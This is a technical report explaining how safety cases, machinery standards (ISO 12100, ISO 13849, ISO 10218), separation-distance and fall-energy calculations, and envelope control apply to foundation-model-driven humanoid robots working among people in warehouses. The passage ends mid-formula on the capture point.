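# Safety cases for mobile robots that work among people and take instructions from a foundation model

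## What is a safety case, and why do these robots need a new kind?

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Mobile robots that work among people need them too, but the case is harder to make for some of the newest robots, especially humanoids, because a foundation model interprets their instructions and chooses their actions. A foundation model is a large AI model that learns from broad data and serves many purposes.

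Suppose a humanoid robot 1.63 m tall and weighing 66 kg carries totes (plastic storage boxes) between the shelves and a conveyor in a warehouse, while people walk through the same aisles. A supervisor says "clear the aisle", and the foundation model has to interpret the instruction. It could mean that the robot should pick up the totes on the floor, get out of the way itself, push a pallet aside, or get the people to leave. Whichever interpretation the model produces, a 66 kg machine then moves among people, and anyone who calls this safe needs to justify the claim.

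The robot is an illustration, not a particular product, but the setting is realistic. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik aim to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reported that Agility Robotics had unveiled a humanoid for work close to people. A safety case should support the claim in that headline that the robot can work safely.

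### Hazard, risk and safety functions

Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary machine safety. *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the International Organization for Standardization's basic design standard, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. The humanoid's hazards include its swinging arm, the gap between its forearm and a shelf upright, which could crush a hand, and its weight if it topples. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The swinging arm is the same hazard in a locked, empty aisle as in a busy one, but the risk in the empty aisle is close to zero because there is nobody to hit.

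Residual risk is the risk that remains after the designer and the user have taken measures to reduce it. ISO accepts that every product has some, so "safe" cannot mean free of risk. The International Electrotechnical Commission, or IEC (2022), defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so the difficulty is deciding which risks are unacceptable.

Somebody has to make that judgement. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), follows guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator and sorts risks to life into three bands. In the lowest band, following current codes and good practice is enough. In the middle band, the responsible party must keep reducing the risk until any further step would cost grossly more than it is worth. In the top band, the risk must be reduced whatever the cost. Only accountable people may decide which band a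 risk belongs in and whether it has been reduced enough. The scheme binds defence contractors, not warehouses, but it shows that deciding a system is "acceptably safe" takes an accountable person as well as test results.

A safety function is a specified protective action, such as stopping when a person comes too close. ISO defines it as a function whose failure immediately increases the risk. IEC gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Engineers determine what the function must do from a hazard analysis, which systematically lists the ways a machine can cause harm. They determine how dependably it must work from an estimate of the risk, and grade that dependability on scales such as the performance level.

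Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly to a hazard, even when parts of the system fail. A scanner that detects a person and slows the robot down is part of functional safety, because it protects people only if the sensor, the logic and the motors all respond correctly. Padding on the humanoid's forearms also makes the robot safer, but it isn't part of functional safety because it works even with the power off.

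### Certificates and safety cases

Buyers of machinery often ask for a certificate. ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes certification as written assurance, from an independent body, that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. An assessor checks the machine against existing requirements, which works well as long as whoever wrote them had that kind of machine and work in mind.

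In a safety case, the maker states what the machine is for and where it will work, and must persuade a sceptical reader that it is safe there. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and ties it to one particular use of the system and the surroundings in which it will run. A certificate for the robot's laser scanner is good evidence within a case, but it is not enough on its own, because even a certified scanner will not detect anyone if it is placed where a tote blocks its view.

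*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice of writing safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. After these disasters, people concluded that someone should have to argue explicitly that a system is safe. The resulting documents can be very long. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions one for an air traffic control system that may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. A gap in the argument is easy to miss in prose of that length, so engineers often present the argument as a diagram instead.

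The graphical notation that they use most is goal structuring notation (GSN). Researchers at the University of York devised it in the early 1990s, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out its current rules. On paper it is a tree of boxes and arrows. A fragment of the warehouse robot's case, written out as text, takes three lines:

- Goal 1: The robot does not injure people who walk in the picking aisles. (Context: The robot is carrying totes between the shelves and the conveyor.)
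- Strategy: Argument over each way in which the robot could injure a walker. (Assumption: The hazard list leaves out no credible way.)
- Goal 2: The robot stops before it reaches a person who steps into its path. (Solution: Records of the stopping tests.)

A goal is a claim that can be true or false. A strategy is the argument that links a claim to the smaller claims beneath it. A solution is a reference to evidence. Context sets the scope of the claim. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported but states openly so that others can object to it. The arrows mean that the lower goals, if true, are enough to establish the goal above them. No goal may support itself, even indirectly. A full case would have a line like Goal 2 for every entry on the hazard list.

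This makes the argument easier to challenge, though the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group points out that it does not make the argument true. For example, a reviewer can ask whether the testers loaded the robot before measuring how fast it stops, or whether the hazard list includes the robot falling onto someone after it has stopped. According to Yu and colleagues, the organisation that develops the system usually prepares the case and reviews it first, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it.

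The context in this fragment covers a robot carrying totes. If someone says "clear the aisle" and the model interprets this as an order to drag a pallet, the robot leaves that context. The safety argument then no longer applies, even if every test record is sound and every safety function works.

### Two ways a foundation model drives a robot

How a robot leaves its context depends partly on how the foundation model controls it. The model may act as a planner, choosing which skills to call, and in what order, from a library that engineers have prepared (walk to a shelf, grasp a tote, set it down). *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety benchmark for humanoids, describes language models in this role as orchestrators that break a command into a sequence of calls to such skills. Given the command "clear the aisle", the model might call skills to find the totes on the floor,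 walk to the nearest, grasp it, carry it to the conveyor, and repeat. Separate control software then moves the joints.

A planner can output a list of skills, but *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) also mentions typed goals, constraints and executable code. In any form, the plan has to match what this robot can do in this place. Researchers call this problem grounding, and *EXIMO* (2026) describes it as a crucial challenge for language-model planners. One remedy is to give the planner a finite set of skills along with the robot's chance of succeeding at each. This keeps the plan within the robot's abilities but does not ensure that the plan is a good idea.

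The alternative is for the model to produce the motion itself. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions; *Physical AI* (2026) names RT-2 and OpenVLA as examples. The actions may be short runs of continuous movement or coded motor commands. A VLA needs no skill library in between and no plan that a person could read. *Show-Harness* (2026) calls the result an "opaque sensorimotor mapping" and adds that a new family of tasks or a new robot body usually requires fresh training data. That paper favours keeping the model above low-level control, so its criticism deserves some caution, but the opacity is a real problem for anyone writing a safety case.

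Some systems combine the two. *EXIMO* describes work in which one model breaks an instruction into simpler ones and a VLA carries out each one. A foundation model may also handle perception, which *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) lists among its uses alongside planning and motion control.

A planner with a skill library is useful for safety because it has to name a skill before anything moves, and ordinary software can compare that name with a list. A VLA working alone doesn't name a skill first, so any check has to act on the instruction before it enters the model or on the motion the model outputs.

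### Envelope control

Older safety cases rely on conditions that a foundation model removes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) names three of them: well-specified system boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes. Developers discover what a modern AI model can do after they have trained it, and its behaviour varies with the wording of a prompt. If another company maintains the model, it may change outside the owner's control. The paper covers AI systems in general, and its case study is a government tool for evaluating tenders, but a 66 kg robot that runs on such a model has all these problems and could also injure someone.

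A robot can also endanger people without hitting them. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request to clean the kitchen carries an unspoken expectation that the robot will not mix bleach with ammonia. Similarly, a person who says "Clear the aisle" expects the robot not to stack the totes against the fire door or move the ladder while someone is on it. Researchers have paid less attention to these dangers. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, and that the adaptation of key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

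Nobody can list in advance every way a model might interpret every sentence. Envelope control therefore limits what the robot can do, however the model interprets a sentence. It makes the robot certifiable by restricting the zones it may enter and the tasks it may do, and by controlling and logging changes to its instructions.

In the warehouse, the zones might be six picking aisles and the strip of floor beside the conveyor, with a lower speed limit wherever people often cross. The tasks might be picking up, carrying and setting down totes of approved types. The robot may then respond to "Clear the aisle" only by moving those totes. If the model chooses to drag a pallet, a check blocks the action before the robot starts. The supervisor may choose among the permitted tasks but may not add one. A named person must approve any new task or newer version of the model, and the change must be recorded.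 Sensors and logic separate from the foundation model enforce the physical limits, so the argument for safety can hold even when the model is wrong.

In the notation, the envelope is the context box, plus some means of keeping the robot inside it. Designers already do part of this. ISO has them begin any risk assessment by setting the machine's limits, including the space it needs, its intended use and foreseeable misuse, and the people who may be nearby, from trained operators to visiting children. A conventional machine mostly stays within its limits because it can do little else. People want to buy a humanoid with a foundation model because it can do much more, and a tighter envelope leaves the buyer less of that ability to use.

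The idea goes by several names, and this report uses "envelope control" for all of them. Engineers of self-driving cars call it an operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which a car may drive itself, while others call it a safety envelope. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) uses the term "operational boundary" and argues that it should specify, among other things, the robot's configuration, tools, loads, object types, workspace, closeness to people and supervision. On this view, a label such as "indoor operation" is too broad because it leaves out details that change the risk. A robot's boundary also has to cover more than a car's, including what its tasks mean and how it handles objects.

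These robots need a new kind of safety case because they differ from fixed industrial robots in two ways. First, they move about and can fall. An arm bolted to the floor has a fixed danger zone, and stopping the arm usually removes the danger. A humanoid's danger zone moves with it, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that an abrupt stop can itself be hazardous while the robot is balancing or bearing a load. Second, nobody fixes their tasks in advance. Engineers can examine a bolted arm's programmed job before they switch it on, but a humanoid's next job may be an instruction that no engineer has considered.

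## How is a fixed industrial robot shown to be safe?

Suppose the same warehouse also has a robot arm bolted to the floor at the end of its conveyor. The arm lifts totes off the belt and stacks them on a pallet in a pattern that a programmer wrote. Engineers have decades of practice in showing that such an arm is safe. They define its use and limits, list its hazards, choose protective measures, decide how dependable each safety function must be, and then check that the finished installation matches those decisions.

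Several standards cover different parts of this work. ISO 12100 sets out risk assessment for all machines. ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 cover the dependability of safety functions. IEC 62061 adapts IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics in all industries, to machinery. ISO 10218 is the robot standard. Part 1 is for the manufacturer of the arm, and Part 2 is for the integrator, the firm that combines the arm with a gripper, a conveyor and safeguards. ISO 10218 takes precedence where it conflicts with a more general standard, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), which compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 chapter by chapter.

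### Limits, hazards and protective measures

The arm's limits include how far it can reach, how heavy a tote it may lift and how long its parts will last. The limits also have to cover foreseeable misuse, which includes defeating safeguards, according to IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers. For example, the designer should expect that somebody in a hurry may tape down the switch on the gate.

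The hazard list has to cover the machine's whole life, including when it isn't stacking. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US workplace safety agency's technical manual, cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during installation, testing, programming and maintenance. In one example, a service worker wiped the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to continue, and the arm struck the worker. A designer who considered only normal stacking would probably miss this hazard. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 has integrators consider 22 kinds of task, up from 10. The list now runs from commissioning to disposal.

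For each hazard, the designer estimates how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether a person could get out of the way. The designer assumes the arm has no protection, because these estimates determine how good the protection must be.

Protective measures then follow in a set order. The designer first tries to remove the hazard, for example by slowing the arm or leaving a gap too wide to trap a hand. The designer next adds safeguards, such as a fence with a gate that stops the arm when opened. Warnings, instructions and training come last and deal with any remaining risk. IFA accepts them in place of technical protection only in exceptional cases, where such protection would be economically unreasonable.

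Many safeguards rely on the control system, so the designer has to write them down as safety functions. One for the stacking arm might say that when somebody opens the gate, the arm stops and stays still until a person outside the fence has closed the gate and pressed reset. The wording affects the later calculations. IFA gives the example of a gate that stops five drives. If the safety function includes all five, the designer must add up their failure rates, and the total may be too high. If only two of the drives can hurt a person at that gate, the designer can include only those two in the function and treat the other stops as ordinary machine control.

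### Performance levels

The designer sets the required performance level (PL) of a safety function by asking whether the injury could be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long (for example, more than once every fifteen minutes), and whether they could avoid the accident once it begins. A blow from the stacking arm could kill, workers enter the cell a few times a shift, and the arm is too fast to dodge, so the required level is PL d. If workers entered every few minutes, it would be PL e, the highest level.

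Each level corresponds to a range of average probabilities that the function fails dangerously in an hour of operation. IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, lists the ranges, and IFA maps them to the safety integrity levels (SIL) in IEC 62061.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
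| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |

At the weak end of PL d, one arm running day and night would lose the safety function about once in 114 years, and at the weak end of PL e about once in 1,140 years. A manufacturer with 1,000 arms that each run 5,000 hours a year accumulates five million hours annually, so at PL d it should expect between one dangerous failure every two years and five a year. Such a failure means that the arm would not have stopped if somebody had opened the gate, which is not yet an injury.

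Ordinary components rarely reach PL d or PL e on their own, so designers use redundancy and diagnostics. A single channel (a gate switch, some logic and a relay that cuts the motors) that fails dangerously once in a million hours has a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is PL c. If a second, independent channel can also stop the arm, the safety function is lost only when both have failed. If nobody ever tests the channels, a failure in one can go unnoticed for years, and the average rate at which the function is lost over twenty years of continuous running is roughly 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is PL d.

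If the controller also tests both channels every day and stops the arm when it finds a fault, the safety function is lost only if the second channel fails within a day of the first, which happens at a rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. Real systems always fail more often than this, because heat, dirt or a short circuit can disable both channels at once. If 2% of failures have such a common cause, those failures alone add 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which puts the function in PL e. ISO 13849-1 therefore requires designers to score their precautions against common causes, and a redundant design needs at least 65 points out of 100.

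Tests also miss some faults. Keyence's *PL Parameters* defines diagnostic coverage as the rate of dangerous failures that the tests detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. Coverage under 60% counts as none, and only 99% or more counts as high.

This arithmetic covers parts that wear out or break at random, but not mistakes in the design. Two channels that run the same faulty program will fail together whenever a situation triggers the fault, however often the controller tests the hardware. Designers have to prevent such mistakes through disciplined development and review, and ISO 13849-1 requires more of both at higher performance levels.

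Next, the designer verifies the safety function by calculating the level it achieves and comparing that with the level required. If it falls short, the designer chooses better components or adds tests, then calculates again. Validation follows, to check that the function works on the real installation. For the stacking arm, an engineer might open the gate while the arm swings the heaviest tote at full speed, measure how long it takes to stop, then disconnect one channel and repeat the test. OSHA advises employers to keep checking stopping performance and safety distances after the arm enters service. It also suggests comparing checksums of the safety settings, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a setting.

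The choice between ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 matters less than the existence of two standards suggests. IFA reports that committee members from both sides judged that the two could achieve a comparable reduction in risk. It also reports that 90% of 715 people in a 2012–13 survey used the ISO standard. ISO and IEC tried to merge the standards and gave up in 2015, but the standards have since become more alike. ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, notes that IEC 62061 is no longer limited to electrical systems and that ISO 13849-1 now contains its own validation chapter.

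### What the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 changed

ISO published the new edition in February 2025, and the EU gave it legal weight under its machinery rules in September 2026. Part 1 grew from 50 pages to 95 and Part 2 from 72 to 223, according to Rocking Robots' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard*. Much of the added text spells out what experts already assumed. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) explains that the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the old one. She led the working group behind the standard and works for a robot maker, so she knows the text well but is not a neutral judge of it.

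The old edition required every safety function to meet PL d and to have a structure that tolerates any single fault. The new one sets a default for each function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by the standards committee member Matthias Umbreit, gives PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for the protective stop. The emergency stop has the lower level because it is a backup for when something has already gone wrong, whereas the protective stop guards people every time they open the gate. Umbreit adds that designers may depart from a default if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment. He calls the annex that holds the defaults informative, while Hartmann and colleagues call it normative, meaning binding. An integrator who wants a lower level should therefore check the text of the standard itself.

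Manufacturers must also now sort robots into two classes. Class I covers robots with moving parts of at most 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 N and a top speed of 250 mm/s. Their safety functions usually need only PL b. All other robots are Class II, including almost any arm that could stack full totes.

The committee also dropped the term "collaborative robot" in favor of "collaborative application", because a light arm with padded joints may be harmless when its gripper is empty but not when it is holding a knife. The integrator must therefore assess the arm, tool, workpiece and program together. The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements as well, since an intruder who changes a speed limit over the network can injure somebody, just as a broken relay can.

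The rules for robots working close to people used to be in a separate technical specification from 2016, ISO/TS 15066. ISO 10218-2 now includes most of it. The formula for separation distance is in a binding annex, and the limits on contact force and pressure are in an informative annex that the main text refers to.

ISO (2016) still lists the old specification as current and due for revision. Nelson Shea wrote in May 2025 that it would eventually become a standard of its own, but *ISO/PWI 15066*, in the catalogue of the Serbian standards institute (ISS), shows that the preliminary project for that standard has been at the stage code for abandoned proposals since February 2025. For a new installation, the text in ISO 10218-2 is the one to follow.

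### Stopping before contact

If workers need to come and go, the integrator may use speed and separation monitoring, which replaces the fence with sensors that stop the arm before anyone can reach it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes the usual industrial version, in which a light curtain surrounds the workspace and the robot stops when somebody crosses it. The curtain must be far enough away that the arm stops before the person reaches it.

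The least distance that allows this is the separation distance, S. It is the sum of the distance that the person walks, the distance that the robot travels before it begins to brake, the distance that it travels while braking, and some allowances:

S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + Sₛ + C

Here vₕ is the person's speed towards the robot and vᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person. Tᵣ is the reaction time, from detection to the start of braking. Tₛ is the braking time and Sₛ is the braking distance. C is the total allowance for how far a hand can reach past the sensor's edge before the sensor detects it, and for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

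Suppose the stacking arm moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and needs another 0.3 s to stop. When sensors don't measure a person's speed, designers assume a walking pace of 1.6 m/s. Let the allowances total 0.3 m.

- The person walks 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m.
- The arm travels 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m before it brakes.
- It travels another 0.15 m while braking, because its average speed is half of 1.0 m/s if it slows evenly.
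- The allowances add 0.30 m.

The separation distance is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 1.19 m. More than half of it is the distance the person walks while the arm reacts and stops, so slower braking increases it substantially. If a heavier tote doubled the braking time to 0.6 s, the separation distance would rise to 1.82 m.

An arm with sensors that measure distance continuously can slow down as a person approaches, rather than run at full speed until it has to stop. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) rearranges the formula to give the highest permissible speed at any distance. With the same braking strength and allowances, the stacking arm could move at about 0.5 m/s when a person was 0.8 m away, but would have to be stationary at 0.46 m.

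Published figures vary a good deal. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 0.8 m for a small arm moving at 0.5 m/s. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates only 0.236 m for an arm moving at 5 m/s, but leaves out the allowances for reaching past the sensor and for error in the person's position. Its braking distance of 50 mm also looks too short, because an arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s in the stated 0.1 s travels 250 mm. Correcting this would raise the total to about 0.44 m before those allowances. Reviewers of a safety case should ask for measured stopping distances.

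### Limiting the force of contact

The alternative is to let the robot touch people and make sure it can't hurt them much. This is called power and force limiting, and many small arms that work without fences use it. The integrator has to distinguish two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the arm bumps into a body part that can move away, such as a shoulder. In quasi-static contact, the arm traps a body part, such as a hand clamped against a table. The limits are stricter for clamping because the pressure continues.

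Force and pressure have separate limits. A push of 100 N through a 20 cm² pad gives a pressure of 5 N/cm², which is mild. The same push through the corner of a metal bracket, with an area of 0.5 cm², gives 200 N/cm². Umbreit explains that the force limit is usually reached first with broad, padded surfaces, and the pressure limit with edges and tools.

The tables cover 29 body regions and are based on pain thresholds, so they are meant to keep contact well below the level that causes serious injury. For clamping, ISO/TS 15066 allows 65 N on the face and 140 N on the chest or hand. The chest and hand limits double when the body part can move away. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition keeps the specification's values and adds a specific risk assessment for contact with the face or head.

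The integrator then has to measure the force and pressure of a collision. A technician places a device with a spring and a soft covering where a body part might be and lets the robot hit it. The technician also has to pick the worst points on the robot's path, which takes experience. Hartmann and colleagues expect the cost of measuring to slow the adoption of collaborative arms where they aren't strictly needed. They also think a fence or separation monitoring will often remain the better choice for fast work, because the limits restrict the robot's speed.

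### Four assumptions

The procedure assumes that engineers know where the robot's base is. They measure the fence, the light curtain and the 1.19 m from a base that does not move. The 2025 edition covers arms on mobile platforms but excludes hazards from the platform's movement (ISO, 2025).

It also assumes a finite list of programmed tasks, which the integrator needed to pick out the heaviest tote and the highest speed to test. ISO 10218-2 treats the task program and the workpieces as part of the application being assessed, so an engineer who changes them has to reassess the risks. OSHA warns that even with a fixed program, the arm's motion is predictable only if the workpiece and surroundings stay the same, and that a rarely used part of the program can still surprise people.

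Removing power has to leave the machine in a safe state. Safe torque off, a common way to remove power, cuts off the energy a motor could use to move. Gravity can still pull an arm down, so ISO 10218-1 requires the manufacturer to make it hold a safe position when the power fails. Diagnostics also depend on this safe state, because finding a failed channel lowers the danger only if the controller can then stop the arm.

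The last assumption is that the people nearby have had training. ISO excludes places open to the public or non-working adults, and OSHA says workers should be trained before their first assignment with a robot. They learn to lock off the power before cleaning a sensor, and not to lean over a light curtain or run towards a moving arm. A visitor hasn't learned any of this, and a separation distance based on a walking pace of 1.6 m/s is too short for somebody who runs.

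## What changes when the robot can walk and fall?

Many warehouses already use mobile robots, most of them on wheels. A typical one is a low cart that drives under a rack of goods, lifts it and carries it across the floor. The cart's danger zone moves with it, unlike the bolted arm's. But when the cart loses power, its brakes engage and it stays upright where it stopped. The main standards for such machines rely on this.

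ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, which include automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots, according to the Estonian standards body's entry for a draft revision (EVS, *Industrial trucks*, 2026). The standard requires a truck to detect people in its path and stop in time, with brakes that engage automatically if the power fails. The American standard ANSI/RIA R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots, including those with an arm, and requires them to stay stable as they travel. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), which presents the findings of IEEE's Humanoid Study Group, points out that R15.08 covers only one cause of instability, a load that is too heavy or too far from the base.

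A wheeled robot at rest stays upright as long as its centre of mass is above its support polygon, the area outlined by the points where it touches the floor. For example, a 100 kg robot with a base 0.6 m wide might have its centre of mass in the middle, 0.3 m from either side. If it holds a 10 kg tote 0.8 m to one side of its centre, the combined centre of mass moves by 10 × 0.8 / 110 = 0.07 m (ignoring the weight of the arm), which leaves a margin of 0.23 m. The wheels stay in the same place under the robot, so an engineer can work this out once for the heaviest tote and the longest reach.

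A humanoid's support polygon changes with every step, and mid-step it shrinks to the sole of one foot. If the 66 kg humanoid holds a 23 kg tote 0.4 m in front of it, the combined centre of mass moves forward by 0.10 m. That is most of the distance from ankle to toe, so the robot has to lean back to stay up. Its motors constantly make corrections like this, even when the robot seems to be standing still.

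### What a fall can do

Cutting the power makes a bolted arm safe, but it can make a humanoid dangerous because the joints go limp and the robot collapses. Brakes can lock the joints, but a robot that locks in mid-stride topples over. Prather and Keller advise engineers to assume that any locked pose is unstable.

The warehouse humanoid is 1.63 m tall and weighs 66 kg, the averages Prather and Keller give for current models. Its centre of mass is about 0.8 m above the floor when it stands and 0.1 m when it lies flat, so a fall releases 66 × 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 450 J. If the robot topples without bending, its head hits the floor at more than 6 m/s, or about 23 km/h.

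Such a fall takes about 1.2 seconds from a lean of five degrees. A person who needs half a second to react can walk about 1.1 m in the time left, which is less than the robot's height. Anyone within 1.63 m in any direction the robot might fall is in danger, and a tote in its hands extends that distance. A 23 kg tote held at a height of one metre also adds about 225 J, which increases the energy of the fall by half.

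The contact limits for collaborative arms are of little use here. The humanoid weighs about 650 N, so resting a quarter of its weight on somebody's trapped chest would exceed the 140 N limit. If a person's chest absorbed only a tenth of the 450 J on impact, over a distance of 5 cm, the average force would be 900 N, more than three times the limit for a brief blow. Prather and Keller write that nobody yet knows what the limits for humanoids should be. They also warn against applying the existing limits to bystanders, because those are for people deliberately working with an arm.

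### Balance becomes part of the safety function

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that an early version of the company's humanoid, Digit, relied on a safety controller outside the robot and fell when communication failed. Agility then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power, whereas a category 0 stop cuts it immediately. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that Digit's motors keep their power until the robot has stopped without falling over.

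A category 1 stop works only if the robot can still balance, and a fault in the balance software may be the reason somebody pressed the stop button. The balance software therefore becomes part of the safety function, along with the sensors and the model of the robot's body that it uses.

Performance levels, which measure failures per hour, are a poor fit for balance, because a humanoid can fall while every component is working if somebody bumps into it too hard. Prather and Keller argue that a success rate describes balance better.

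Suppose people trigger a protective stop six times an hour, and the robot stays upright in 999 stops out of 1,000. It will fall about once every 167 hours. PL d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, so to match it, the robot would have to fall less than once in six million stops. The comparison is rough because many falls would hurt nobody, but people would be nearby during these falls, since they triggered the stops.

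Car makers have a similar problem, because a self-driving car can misjudge a scene without any part failing. They use a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. Prather and Keller recommend a comparable analysis for humanoids, in addition to the usual functional safety work.

### Freeze, step away, sit or fall

A humanoid that detects a person nearby, or a fault in itself, can respond in several ways. The times below are rough estimates for a robot of this size.

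| Response | Time needed | Power needed | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze with both feet down | One or two steps, about a second | Continuous, to keep its balance | A shove or a flat battery can still topple it from full height |
| Step away | A few seconds | Enough to walk and to sense its surroundings | It may walk into a shelf or another person |
| Crouch or sit | One to three seconds | Full power until it is down, then little or none if the pose is stable | It may lose its balance on the way, pinch a hand or block the aisle |
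| Controlled fall | About a second | A short burst, possibly from a reserve | It hits the floor and anything in the way |

Freezing is quick and makes sense when somebody is only walking past, but a fall would still release all 450 J. If the robot crouches and lowers its centre of mass by 0.4 m, a later fall releases only about 190 J and reaches less far. A robot that sits securely on the floor can switch off its motors, which makes sitting the closest equivalent to the bolted arm's safe state. However, the robot might need two seconds to get down, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time, so it has to detect people early.

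To step away, the robot has to detect what is around it, and in a picking aisle it can only move forwards or backwards. Safety standards often forbid a machine from introducing new hazards while it stops, but a humanoid may have to swing an arm or take an extra step to stay upright.

A controlled fall is the last resort. Prather and Keller propose a scale for how a robot responds to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. At the lowest level, the robot cuts all power. At higher levels, it curls into a smaller shape, or looks for a safe way to stop and keeps enough reserve power in its joints to finish the movement. At the highest level, it always positions itself so that it would fall away from people if it collapsed. That might work with one person nearby, but in an aisle with people on both sides there may be no safe direction to fall.

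A good design would probably combine several responses. For example, the robot could freeze first, sit down if the person stays, and choose a direction to fall only after it loses its balance. Soft surfaces, airbags and a low centre of mass would help too.

### Digit 5

In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without the barriers that earlier models needed. According to Claims Journal, the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect nearby people, then stops or sits down if needed to avoid a collision. It also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves, and it can carry 50 pounds (about 23 kg).

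A second layer of protection is outside the robot. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes a pendant from FORT Robotics that lets a manager stop a robot immediately, and systems that give the robot information its own sensors can't provide. These systems could help at the end of an aisle, where a shelf hides an approaching person from the robot.

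Agility calls its goal "cooperative safety". In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, the company says that a robot coming down an aisle must recognise a person and then power off parts of itself, and that it has solved this problem. The arms are fairly easy to power off, but the legs are harder because the robot needs them to stay upright until it has sat down.

So far the public evidence consists of a robot and its maker's description of what it does. Claims Journal's report mentions no certification and gives no stopping distance, detection rate or success rate for sitting down. Agility said shortly before the launch that every Digit in the field worked behind barriers, so the fleet's operating hours are little evidence of how the new model handles people who walk up to it. Koetsier (2026) argues in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished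 demonstration shows what a robot can do in ideal conditions, not in the rare and messy situations that determine whether it is safe.

Agility plans to ship Digit 5 in 2027. An assessor could certify parts of it before then, such as the emergency stop or the safety controller, under existing functional safety standards. But nobody can yet certify the whole robot against an international standard for balancing robots, because ISO has not finished writing one.

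### What the IEEE study group proposes

An IEEE study group looked at how to classify humanoid robots, how to measure their stability and how people respond to them. The group had more than 60 members and worked for over a year, according to *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025).

The group declined to define "humanoid" because it found that any strict definition left out too many robots and any loose one was useless. It suggests grading all robots by what they can do instead. On its example scale for mobility, a bolted arm is at level 0, a stable wheeled robot at level 1, and a robot that must actively balance at level 2. A balancing robot that also takes steps is at level 3, and one that can steady itself with a handrail is at level 4. These levels are more useful in a safety case than the word "humanoid", because a human-shaped torso on a stable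 wheeled base doesn't have the falling problem described above.

The group considers stability the main barrier to using humanoids around people, and found no published standard that measures it for robots that balance. Researchers have several candidate measures, including how far the robot sways and how much angular momentum it can tolerate. One of the most useful is the capture point, the spot on the floor where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. In the simplest model, it is at

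x + v√(h/g)

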